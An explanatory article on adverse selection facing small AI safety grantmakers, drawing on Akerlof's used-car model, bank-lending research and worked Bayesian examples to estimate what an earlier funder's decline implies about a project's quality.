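# Adverse selection among applicants to small AI safety funders

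## The funders and the worry about declined projects

Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Coefficient Giving, the largest, gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while several others give a few million, often in grants that would support one researcher for a few months. When one of these small funders receives a promising application, it has reason to ask whether a better-resourced funder has already turned the project down. If that is often the case, the small funder faces adverse selection, which means that its pool of candidates is worse than it looks because better-informed parties have already taken or refused some of them.

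Linch Zhang set out the worry publicly in August 2023, in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Zhang was then a part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. The post addressed new grantmakers and wealthy donors who wanted to choose grants themselves. It focused on projects that are fairly well known in effective altruism, the movement many AI safety donors come from. If such a project still has no money from the existing funders, the post argues, there is a decent chance that some of them have evaluated it and decided against it, sometimes for private reasons.

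The LTFF has since closed. Its managers announced the closure in August 2026, by which time the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. EA Funds, the programme that housed it, launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in its place. The managers said other work now seemed a better use of their time than grantmaking. They also cited the legal and reputational difficulties that grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent projects created for the charity behind the fund.

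### Akerlof's used cars

The standard illustration of adverse selection is the market for used cars. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but buyers cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the cars for sale are worse than the cars on the road. Buyers who understand this offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

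Akerlof gave a numerical version in which the market disappears. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners value a car at exactly its quality. Buyers value the same car 50% more, so selling any car could benefit both sides. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars that are worth *p* or less to them, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 3/2 × *p*/2, or 3*p*/4, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market too, so nobody trades. If owners knew as little as buyers, both would judge every car by the overall average of 1, and any price between 1 and 1.5 would suit both sides.

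The term "adverse selection" comes from insurance. As premiums for older people rise, the healthy ones stop buying, and the insurer is left mostly with customers who expect to claim.

### From cars to grants

Like the car's owner, grant applicants know more than any funder about their own competence and about how their last project went. In grantmaking, another funder's judgement is also hidden. A foundation with more staff may have called referees, read the earlier work and decided against the project, while the next funder sees only the application. The applicant may not know the foundation's reasons either.

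Akerlof's paper has an example closer to the funders' situation than used cars. Large banks in Indian cities charged their best customers 6 to 10 per cent interest, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent. Akerlof expected that a middleman who borrowed at the bank's rate and lent at close to the moneylender's would lose money despite the gap in rates. Unlike the moneylender, the middleman would not know the villagers personally, so he would attract all the bad risks.

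Economists later analysed the same problem in banking. Broecker's *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (1990) models banks that test applicants independently and imperfectly. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average quality of those who get credit falls. Shaffer's *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1997) examines rejected applicants who go from one bank to the next.

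An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism in Shaffer's model. Suppose 50 good borrowers and 50 bad ones apply to a bank that judges each borrower correctly four times in five. The bank lends to 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones. The 10 good and 40 bad borrowers it rejects then apply to a second bank, which is just as accurate and approves 8 of the good and 8 of the bad. Bad borrowers therefore receive a fifth of the first bank's loans but half of the second's.

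Shaffer also looked for the effect in American data. A new bank should suffer most, since it faces a backlog of people existing banks have already rejected. Across nearly half a million quarterly observations from 1986 to 1995, new banks in their third to sixth years wrote off loans at roughly double the rate of mature banks. Inexperience might explain some of this, though Shaffer thought it unlikely because regulators require new banks to start with experienced managers. By the same reasoning, a new fund such as TAIF should at first expect a worse pool of applicants than an established fund.

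The banking analogy is limited because all banks want repayment, while funders disagree about which projects are worth funding. A decline from one funder should therefore be weaker evidence for the next funder than a rejected loan is for the next bank.

### The funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated 1 November) gives the current scale of these funders' grantmaking. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and Manifund is one of the funders it lists. The average grant in the table below is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

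| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | about $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 | about $390,000 | $64 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 (projects) | about $41,000 | $8 million |
| LTFF, now TAIF | $1.2 million | 20 | about $58,000 | $4 million |

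In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave nearly 70 times as much as Manifund and about 350 times as much as the LTFF. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By the time it announced its new name, it had helped them give away more than $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

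The $409 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field, up from $168 million the year before. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 on this measure too. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and it usually finds grantees through its own research, but it also runs some open calls.

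The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) falls between the giant and the small funders in size. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, has funded it since 2019. In its S-process, part-time evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each project, and an algorithm divides the money accordingly. Moskovitz joined as a second funder for the main round of 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended. A project that Coefficient Giving has declined can therefore still get some of Moskovitz's money through SFF, where different people judge it.

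In its busiest period, from March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600. In 2020 it had made only 34 grants, as a former manager recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*. It still gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but made only 20 grants in 2025, so the figure in the table understates how large the fund used to be.

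TAIF has taken over the niche with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million in seed money. EA Funds wants it to back individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones, typically with less than $150,000 and rarely with more than $300,000. EA Funds says larger funders usually operate above this level. TAIF had published no grants by 1 November 2026, so outsiders cannot yet judge what kind of applicants it has attracted.

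Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a platform where anyone can post a proposal publicly and donors can fund it directly. It also gives budgets to regrantors, people who make grants on their own judgement with money from a donor or platform. These budgets were $100,000 or more, and typical grants were $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Each regrantor decides alone and publishes their reasoning. Manifund can veto a grant but says it defers strongly to the regrantor, so one enthusiastic regrantor can fund a project that a larger funder's staff have refused.

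Other funders are now starting to make small grants. By Manifund's count, BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. An applicant with a modest project has more places to apply than when Zhang wrote, and any of these new funders may have declined a project before another funder sees it.

### Three separate claims

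People who raise the worry often treat three claims as one, although each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the pool contains many declined projects, that these projects are worse than others, and that funding them does harm.

Declined projects are plausibly common. The LTFF left about 600 applications unfunded in its busiest year, and those applicants were free to try elsewhere. Manifund could therefore receive projects that the LTFF had declined, just as the LTFF could receive projects that Open Philanthropy had declined. But a project without money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, may never have been considered there. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it expected to fund very few unsolicited proposals and might not answer them. If it never considered a project, the lack of funding is much less informative than a decline.

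Small funders can also support a project before larger funders do. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund chose that example to raise money for regranting, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Regrantors themselves consider whether other funders have already turned a project down. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship in June 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records the published explanation, which was that the project had fallen between existing funders and so "there's not adverse selection in funding this".

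A project that a larger funder has actually declined is a worse bet than an untested one only if that funder was judging quality and judged it reasonably well. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, and it names staff time as its main constraint. Manifund told its regrantors that Open Philanthropy sometimes passed on an opportunity because of reputational risk, and sometimes lacked information or was wrong. Manifund has an interest in saying so, but Coefficient Giving's own account also suggests that some declined projects are good.

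Italian banks can see in a public credit register whether other lenders have rejected a firm in the past six months. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene (2014), in *Sharing information on lending decisions*, found that firms with more rejections were more likely to stop looking for a loan. But among the firms that kept applying, past rejections went with a higher chance of approval on average. Their explanation is that applying takes time and effort, and firms with sound projects are more willing to make that effort, so persistence is a good sign. The pattern reversed for firms whose quality is hard for a lender to judge. A first-time applicant with no track record is more like those firms, so the average result offers small funders little reassurance. Small funders also often have to guess whether an applicant has been rejected elsewhere, which the Italian banks could look up.

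A bank that lends to a bad borrower can lose no more than the loan. A grant that produces nothing similarly wastes the money, along with whatever it would have done elsewhere, but a grant can also fund a harmful project, one that leaves the world worse off than if it had never started. Funders of early-stage work already accept ordinary failure. EA Funds expects most of TAIF's grants to yield little or nothing and relies on an occasional great success to make up for the rest. Such a fund can tolerate many weak projects in its applicant pool, provided that some excellent ones remain and the weak ones do no harm.

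## How applications reach small funders

A small funder may receive a project after a larger funder has declined it, but projects also arrive in other ways. The applicant may have written to several funders at once, or to nobody else. A regrantor may have sought out the project. Or the larger funder may not make grants of that size or kind, so nobody there has judged it. How much a small funder should worry about adverse selection depends on how common each route is.

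No small AI safety funder appears to have published the share of its applicants whom another funder had already declined. The nearest figure comes from Asya Bergal, who in 2023 chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) while also working at Open Philanthropy. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linch, calebp and colleagues, Bergal estimated that around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. On that estimate, Open Philanthropy could have declined at most about 10% of these higher-rated applicants.

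This was one person's estimate, and it leaves out the applicants whom the LTFF rated poorly. If the two funders tended to agree, Open Philanthropy's rejects would be more common among those applicants, so their share of the whole pool could be higher. The stronger applicants matter more to how the money is spent, though, because they get the grants. The estimate also leaves out any project that Open Philanthropy's staff looked into and dropped without receiving an application.

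The LTFF probably had the data for a better answer, because a commenter on Linch Zhang's post about adverse selection said that the fund's form already asked whether applicants had sought or received Open Philanthropy money for the project. The most useful figure would be the share of a year's applications that were for projects a named larger funder had already evaluated and refused. Applicants who never approached that funder, were still waiting for an answer, or were turned away without an evaluation would need separate counts. The same breakdown for successful applications would show how much of the money goes to declined projects. EA Funds could include these numbers in the quarterly reports it has promised on TAIF, the first of which is due before the end of 2026.

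### Projects no larger funder has considered

According to Bergal, Open Philanthropy had no open call in September 2023 for work directly on AI safety problems. Bergal thought the LTFF's best opportunities were mostly in such work. Open Philanthropy still funded some researchers its staff found in other ways, but only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Bergal cautioned against concluding much about a project just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

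Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, guessed in the same thread that if most of the LTFF's grantees applied to Open Philanthropy, some would hear nothing for months. Others would quickly hear that Open Philanthropy had no time to evaluate them and that they should try funders such as the LTFF. Habryka later added that Open Philanthropy might instead fund a small fraction and reject the rest. An applicant who received the quick reply could truthfully tell the next funder that Open Philanthropy had turned the project down, although nobody there had assessed it. A form with only a yes-or-no question about rejections by other funders would record this as a decline.

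By 2025, Open Philanthropy had published a request for technical research proposals. Its technical team still had only three people investigating grants, but it expected to make more than $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024. A technical researcher without Open Philanthropy funding was therefore more likely in 2025 than in 2023 to have been evaluated by it.

The table below shows who could apply to each of several funders in November 2026, according to Manifund's funder bulletin. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises major donors, while Macroscopic and Astralis are European non-profits that make grants.

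| Funder | Who can apply | Grant size |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Applicants to specific calls, mostly for field-building and new organisations | $12,000 to $160 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Nobody at present; it opens occasional calls | Not given |
| Macroscopic | Anyone by email, but most proposals get no reply | $100,000 to $15 million |
| Astralis | Nobody; it takes no unsolicited requests | Not given |
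| BlueDot Impact | Anyone, at any time | $100 to $200,000 |
| TAIF | Anyone, at any time | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 |
| Manifund | Anyone who posts a public proposal | Up to $500,000 |

Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis each expected to give $100 million or more in 2026, but most small projects cannot get a decision from them. Coefficient Giving's newest call, Project Tailwind, offers founders $200,000 or more to start AI safety organisations. The bulletin lists no Coefficient Giving call for a single researcher who needs $50,000 for a technical project. Such a researcher may apply to TAIF without having been rejected by a larger funder, because they had none to apply to.

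One reason for the gap, according to EA Funds, is that larger funders can rarely evaluate small grants or reply within weeks. Its *Transformative AI Fund* page says that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot runs.

But a large funder can still turn a small request into a bigger one. Around 2024, the researcher Jason Gross asked Open Philanthropy for $10,000 for computing. A grantmaker there encouraged more ambitious plans, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and a start-up, Theorem. When this happens, small funders lose a strong applicant they might otherwise have seen, so their pool gets worse even though the large funder has declined nobody.

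Competition of this kind should be strongest between funders that make similar grants. Zhang thought it had affected the Future Fund, a large longtermist funder that opened in 2022 and has since closed. The fund was trying to spend a lot of money quickly, and some of its applications were ones that Open Philanthropy had not funded. Linch and colleagues record that Zhang considered this "much less of a problem at LTFF's scale". By the same argument, TAIF should now ask about BlueDot and Manifund at least as often as about Coefficient Giving.

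### First applications

Before other funders set up programmes for small grants, the LTFF was the obvious place to apply. In 2024 it described itself as the most obvious, and sometimes the only, place to seek funding for a significant fraction of technical AI safety research. It was raising money at the time, so it had reason to stress how few alternatives there were. But Bergal made a similar point in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* when stepping down as chair, crediting the move from three fixed rounds a year to rolling applications with bringing in opportunities that other funders did not have.

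Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, looked at how roughly 200 applicants had heard of the LTFF. Between 50% and 60% named the effective altruism community, including its forum, local groups and personal connections. Another 10% to 15% came through training programmes. Parikh's rough breakdown has no category for people referred by another funder, though "recommendations from experienced members", at 5% to 10%, might include a few. The numbers are consistent with most applicants coming on their own initiative, but someone who heard of the LTFF from a friend could still have applied elsewhere first.

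One large group of applicants had already been selected for MATS, a research training programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors. The LTFF said in 2024 that more than two-thirds of the scholars in a typical MATS cohort applied to it, many or most of them with competitive applications. They often wanted money to continue research they had begun there. In 2023, the LTFF had described applications from MATS participants as urgent and better than usual.

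These scholars had a mentor who knew their work and, in many cases, a project already under way. A small funder that receives many such applications has a better applicant pool than one that mostly hears from people other funders have refused. There may still be some adverse selection, because scholars who already had a job offer had less reason to apply. If so, employers rather than other funders would have taken the strongest candidates.

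### Career changers and the move to BlueDot

Open Philanthropy ran an open programme for people changing careers, and its grants looked much like the LTFF's grants for career transitions. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* page, from before the programme moved in September 2026, invited applications from individuals in any country and at any career stage. One of its examples is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and try some interpretability projects, which examine how AI models work internally.

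Coefficient Giving planned to answer every application to the programme, so a refusal is much better evidence that someone looked at the applicant than silence after an unsolicited research proposal is. The programme could also turn down promising people who had found equivalent support elsewhere, which means a refusal is not always a judgement of quality.

On 4 September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people retraining in AI safety to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. BlueDot's staff had evaluated applications jointly with Coefficient Giving since May, but Coefficient Giving had made the final decisions. BlueDot can now decline these applicants, and Coefficient Giving no longer has a dedicated programme for them. If TAIF asked applicants only about Coefficient Giving, someone BlueDot declined in October could honestly answer that they had never applied there.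 TAIF would then miss a decline that it would have learned about from the same question a year earlier.

The two programmes cover somewhat different people. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants support only full-time work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's programme also paid for graduate degrees and had supported at least one student's part-time study. A person who wants to keep a job and study in the evenings may now apply to TAIF because BlueDot's terms exclude them, regardless of their ability.

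### Applications after a decline

Some projects reach a funder after another has rejected them. One case in Linch Zhang's post is an LTFF application flagged as already rejected by a different longtermist grantmaker. An LTFF manager also looked into grants that private donors had made on the assumption that the LTFF would fund the projects anyway, and found that the LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

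The LTFF did not discourage rejected applicants from applying elsewhere. When someone asked in 2023 how applicants should take a rejection, Zhang replied that the fund made many mistakes, and that people who were still excited about a project could reasonably look for money elsewhere. In the same thread, Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, invited the LTFF to send projects it had rejected, especially those it thought beneficial but below its funding bar. Users of a platform filled this way would at least know that it consisted largely of rejected projects.

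Small funders themselves now decline many applicants. In a $1 million round that closed in July 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications and funded 33. That left 548 applicants who might try TAIF, BlueDot or a regrantor next. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581, so at least 58 endorsed applicants were not funded. If a tenth of the 548 applied to TAIF, it would receive about 55 more applications. For comparison, the LTFF received 211 applications in all of 2020.

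An earlier rejection is therefore more likely to have come from another small funder than the original worry about Open Philanthropy implies. That funder may have reviewed the application quickly and had little money available, so the next funder needs to know who rejected it.

### Several applications at once

Many applicants apply to another funder before hearing back from the first. In 2023 the LTFF warned applicants that it might miss their deadlines and encouraged those with urgent requests to apply to other funders as well. Zhang's impression was that Lightspeed Grants, a newer funder, shared a number of applicants with the LTFF.

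Adverse selection can occur even when people apply to every funder on the same day, because funders answer at different speeds. Decisions on BlueDot's career grants take 12 days on average, by Manifund's count, and decisions on its grants of up to $20,000 take five. TAIF says it responds in six to eight weeks, though its form currently warns of longer delays. Suppose 40 people apply to BlueDot and TAIF on the same morning and BlueDot funds the best ten within a fortnight. Those ten may withdraw from TAIF or ask it for less. The applicants who still need the full amount when TAIF's staff read the applications would then be the 30 BlueDot refused.

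The slower funder is in the same position as the second bank in Shaffer's model, even though everyone applied to both funders at once. It can reduce the problem by answering sooner. Asking applicants about their other applications only when they apply would not help, because those applications are all still pending.

### Projects that regrantors find themselves

A regrantor can approach people directly instead of waiting for applications. Neel Nanda asked Forethought, a group that studies how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, to apply for money on Manifund, and gave it $200,000 in February 2026. Four other regrantors added $165,000. The combined $365,000 was nearly a fifth of the $2 million that regrantors spent in the grantmaking cycle from April 2025 to June 2026.

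A regrantor who invites a project has chosen it, rather than receiving it because nobody else would fund it. Other funders may still have turned it down. Another regrantor noted that Forethought seemed short of money, and a regrantor who wants to know why still has to ask.

Many of the regrantors' other grants were too small to interest a large foundation. Of the 146 that Manifund lists for the cycle, 111 were for less than $12,000, the smallest Coefficient Giving grant in its bulletin. They include $900 for a student to present research at a conference and $500 for emergency travel. Several regrantors often contribute to the same project, so a project's total funding can be larger. But a major foundation is unlikely to have already considered and refused many of the smallest requests.

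Regrantors also support well-known organisations that other funders avoid. Four of them gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and an events venue. Two of the four wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual sources. They knew this when they decided to fund Lightcone, so undisclosed refusals by other funders were less of a danger to them than to a donor new to the field.

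### Well-known projects without funding

EA Funds warns that individual donors mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks. Other funders have heard of these organisations too, and the longer an organisation has been looking for money, the more chances those funders have had to refuse it. Zhang warns about well-known projects but makes an exception for projects that a donor hears about through very private networks, because they are less likely to have applied to any existing fund.

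An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose four funders act independently, and each has an even chance of considering a well-known project in a given year and funds 30% of the projects it considers. Any one funder then has a 50% chance of not considering the project, a 35% chance of declining it and a 15% chance of funding it. If the project is still unfunded at the end of the year, the 15% is ruled out, so the chance that this funder never considered it is 50/85, or about 59%. The chance that none of the four considered it is 0.59 to the fourth power, or about 12%, which leaves about an 88% chance that at least one declined it.

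If only a few friends know about the project and each funder has a 5% chance of considering it, the same calculation gives a 13% chance that a funder has already declined it. After two years without money, that chance is about 99% for the well-known project and 25% for the private one.

The calculation treats the funders as independent, but they often share the same gaps. If none of them takes applications for a certain kind of work, a project can be well known and go unfunded for years without anyone having evaluated it. In 2023, for example, even a well-known technical researcher could have had no open call at Open Philanthropy to apply to. A project's age is therefore informative only if funders with money for that kind of work could have considered it during that time.

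Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, commented on Bergal's post that busy managers relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. A project found through friends is less likely to have been rejected by another funder without the new funder knowing, but it may also have had less scrutiny from people outside the network.

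## What a second funder should infer from an earlier decline

A second funder that learns of an earlier decline should lower its estimate of the chance that the project is good, meaning worth funding by the second funder's own standards. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment, which depends on how common good projects are, how often the earlier funder declines good projects, and how often it declines bad ones.

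### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real funder. Suppose 1,000 proposals exist, of which 200 (20%) are good. The first funder reviews them all and accepts 70% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It therefore funds 140 good projects and 80 bad ones, so 64% of its grants go to good projects. It declines the other 60 good projects and 720 bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a declined project is good is:

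P(good | declined) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 7.7%

All 780 declined projects now apply to a second funder, which is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It approves 42 of the 60 good projects and 72 of the 720 bad ones, so only 37% of its grants go to good projects. With the same accuracy, it would have reached 64% in a pool that no other funder had screened.

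The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 1:4, or one good project for every four bad ones. Good projects are a third as likely as bad ones to be declined (30% against 90%), so a decline changes the odds to 1:12. Good projects are seven times as likely to be approved (70% against 10%), so the second funder's approval changes the odds to 7:12, a 37% chance that the project is good.

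A project with one decline and one approval is therefore almost twice as likely to be good as a project nobody has reviewed. The approval outweighs the decline because these funders approve few bad projects but decline many good ones. After two independent declines, a third funder's approval would raise the probability to only 16%, which is below the 20% for an unreviewed project.

Whether 37% is high enough depends on how much a good project achieves. Suppose a bad project achieves nothing, and a good one achieves *v* times as much as a grant of the same size that just meets the second funder's bar. A grant then clears the bar if the project's chance of being good is above 1/*v*. This means *v* has to be at least 1.6 for an approved project from a fresh pool, and at least 2.7 for an approved project that another funder has declined.

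*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) advises new grantmakers that most of their value will come from finding projects worth many times their bar, such as ten times. If good projects are worth ten times the bar and bad projects do no harm, an approved project with one earlier decline is still worth 3.7 times the bar on average.

A funder that cannot read every proposal should start with the fresh ones, even if it would be willing to fund some that were previously declined. In the example, reviewing 100 fresh proposals leads to 14 good grants, compared with about five from reviewing 100 declined ones.

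### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the result depends on what the first funder did. In every row, 20% of all projects are good, and the second funder accepts 70% of good projects and 10% of bad ones.

| What happened before | Chance that the project is good | Chance after the second funder approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the project | 20% | 64% |
| The first funder reviewed and declined it | 7.7% | 37% |
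| It has no funding, and the first funder considers 30% of projects | 17% | 59% |
| The first funder declined it, but turns away half of all projects regardless of merit | 15% | 54% |
| A very strict funder declined it | 14% | 54% |
| A lenient funder declined it | 4% | 23% |

A lack of funding is weak evidence that a project is bad if the first funder considers only 30% of projects. In that case, the funder never looked at three-quarters of the unfunded projects, so an unfunded project is nearly as likely to be good as a new one.

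A funder may also decline projects because they fall outside its remit or carry a reputational risk that only it faces. Suppose it rejects half of all projects for such reasons and judges the other half on merit, as before. Slightly more than half of its declines are then unrelated to merit, and a declined project has a 15% chance of being good. More generally, this chance is an average of 20% for declines unrelated to merit and 7.7% for declines on merit, weighted by each kind's share of all declines. Those shares would have to be determined empirically for real funders.

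Niki Kotsenko suggested in a comment on Linch Zhang's post about adverse selection that a rejection would not be a negative signal if all rejections happened because the funder had run out of money. That is correct if the money ran out before anyone read the proposal. But if the funder reviewed the project, wanted to support it and then had no money left, the rejection is a positive signal. In the example, such a project has a 64% chance of being good, and a second approval raises this to 92%. The endorsed applicants who got no grant in the grantmaking.ai round were in roughly this position.

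How selective the first funder is also matters. *Sequential Credit Markets* (Axelson and Makarov, 2016) models an entrepreneur who approaches investors one at a time. Investors who believe the entrepreneur asked for very favourable terms treat an earlier rejection as less bad news, because even a good project could easily have failed to get those terms. A decline from a grant funder with a very high bar is similar, because even a good applicant could easily have failed to meet it.

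The strict funder in the table accepts 35% of good projects and 2% of bad ones, while the lenient funder accepts 90% and 40%. The strict funder is much better at avoiding bad grants, but it turns down so many good projects that its declines are weak evidence that a project is bad. A decline from the lenient funder is much stronger evidence.

A funder's acceptance rate can limit how much a second funder can infer from a decline. The grantmaking.ai round funded 33 of 581 applicants. If 20% of the applicants were good, about 116 were. Even if all 33 grants went to good applicants, 83 of the 548 rejected applicants, or 15%, would be good. A decline in that round could not by itself justify lowering a 20% estimate below 15%.

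The second funder's accuracy matters too. If it accepted 50% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, 17% of the previously declined projects it approved would be good, compared with 38% of those it approved from a fresh pool. A donor with little expertise therefore has more reason to avoid declined projects than an experienced grantmaker does.

### When both funders ask the same advisers

The calculations so far assume that the two funders make their mistakes independently. But in a small field, they may ask the same researchers about an applicant. Suppose that both funders follow the same adviser's opinion for half of all projects, and that their judgements are independent for the other half.

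The second funder then repeats the decline for half of the 780 projects. It approves 21 good projects and 36 bad ones from the rest. That is half as many of each as it would otherwise have funded, so the share of good projects among its grants is still 37%. If the funders always followed the same adviser, the second would reject everything the first had rejected.

The share of good projects among the second funder's approvals stays at 37% only because the funders share their mistakes about good and bad projects equally. If the shared advisers overlook unusual good projects, but the funders' mistakes about bad projects remain independent, the second funder approves 21 good projects and 72 bad ones, and the share falls to 23%. If the funders share only their mistakes about bad projects, the second funder approves 42 good projects and 36 bad ones, and the share rises to 54%.

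The first of these patterns resembles a concern in Zhang's post that well-coordinated grantmakers are more likely to make the same errors. Zhang thought a network of independent funders might be less likely to overlook unusual but excellent projects. In the example, an independent second funder supports 42 of the 60 good projects that the first one missed, but also makes 72 bad grants.

A third funder should also infer less from two declines when they are correlated. Two independent declines reduce the chance that a project is good to 2.7%. If the first two funders share advisers for half of their projects, the chance falls only to 5.4%, and if they always share advisers, the second decline adds no information.

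Shaffer analyses the banking equivalent, a "common filter" such as a credit score that every lender uses. Borrowers who fail it at one bank fail it at all of them. Shaffer calculates that a shared test with 53% accuracy would produce the same rate of losses as 20 banks using independent tests that are each 90% accurate, because independent tests give bad borrowers up to 20 chances to pass.

But almost half of the good borrowers would fail that shared test, while nearly all good borrowers could get a loan under the independent tests. For a funder whose main fear is missing an excellent project, that loss would outweigh the benefit.

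Some of Shaffer's data are consistent with this analysis. In a sample of nearly 3,000 established American banks in 1990, those with more local rivals wrote off a larger share of their commercial loans. Shaffer found no significant effect for consumer loans, for which lenders often use the same credit bureaus. There are other possible explanations. For example, credit card companies compete nationally, so the number of local banks may matter less.

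### Evidence from lending

The closest formal work on this problem is in the bank-lending literature. In Broecker's model, borrowers apply to all the banks at once and can choose the cheapest loan on offer, but the effect is similar to borrowers going from bank to bank after failing a test. A bank that charges more than its rivals gets the borrowers whom the cheaper banks refused, so each bank has a reason to undercut the others to attract better borrowers.

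The worked example also shows Broecker's result that average quality falls as banks are added. Together, two independent funders support 182 good projects and 152 bad ones, so 54% of all grants go to good projects, compared with 64% with one funder. But they also support 42 more good projects than one funder did, so a lower average does not mean that fewer good projects get funded.

*Interbank Competition with Costly Screening* (Freixas, Hurkens and colleagues, 2004) adapts Broecker's model so that borrowers apply to one bank at a time. It also shows that if borrowers who pass one test and fail another lose a bank money on average, the bank should ignore its own favourable test when it knows that a rival has rejected the borrower.

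When a test is equally accurate for good and bad borrowers, one pass and one fail cancel out. The bank then knows no more than if the borrower had never been tested, and the model assumes that lending to untested borrowers is unprofitable. The results don't cancel out if the test never passes a bad borrower, because one pass then proves the borrower is good, or if it never fails a good borrower, because one fail then proves the borrower is bad. A second funder should therefore ask how often the first one rejects good projects, as well as how often it funds bad ones.

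Freixas and colleagues also find that a bank with a weaker test gets worse applicants even when it charges the same rate as its rival. Good borrowers apply first to the rival because it is more likely to recognise them, while bad borrowers start with the bank with the weaker test, which is more likely to approve them by mistake. A small funder with a reputation for cursory reviews could likewise attract weak projects before any other funder has declined them.

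Axelson and Makarov (2026), in *Leveraging to Lend*, assume that investors can see how many others have rejected an entrepreneur. They find that investors become stricter with each rejection, as Bayes' rule implies they should, but that standards are still too lax. An investor with a low standard leaves later investors worse off, because a project that fails even an easy test is likely to be bad. Neither that investor nor the entrepreneur takes this harm into account.

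We need data from two lenders on the same people to measure how much worse rejected borrowers are. *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market* (Carmichael, 2017) uses records from Prosper and Lending Club, the two largest American platforms for investor-funded personal loans. The winner's curse is that whoever wins an auction, or funds a project, tends to be the one who overestimated its value most.

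Neither platform published names, so Carmichael matched applications made to both on the same day by people who lived in the same small town and had been in their jobs equally long. This identified 192 Prosper borrowers whom Lending Club had rejected, and a check with shifted dates suggested that about 98% of the matches were correct. These borrowers were about twice as likely to default as other Prosper borrowers with the same loan size, interest rate and term. For a typical loan at 19% interest, Carmichael estimates that the rejection lowered the expected return from 7% to −6%.

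An earlier decline can be important for judging one applicant but have little effect on the fund as a whole. Only 2% to 3% of Prosper borrowers had been rejected by Lending Club, so their effect on Prosper's overall annual return was about 0.25 percentage points. Asya Bergal's estimate implied that Open Philanthropy could have declined at most about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants. If a tenth of a funder's grants go to declined projects and the rest to fresh ones, 61% of its grants are good in the worked example, instead of 64%.

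The 2014 draft of the Italian study of firms with visible rejections, by Albertazzi and colleagues, linked past rejections to a higher chance of approval. The published version, *Information externalities in the credit market and the spell of credit rationing* (Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene, 2017), reports that past rejections reduce that chance. The six-month limit on what banks could see helped the researchers isolate the effect of the information. The published result is evidence of how banks react to a rejection, while Carmichael's data show that such a reaction can be justified.

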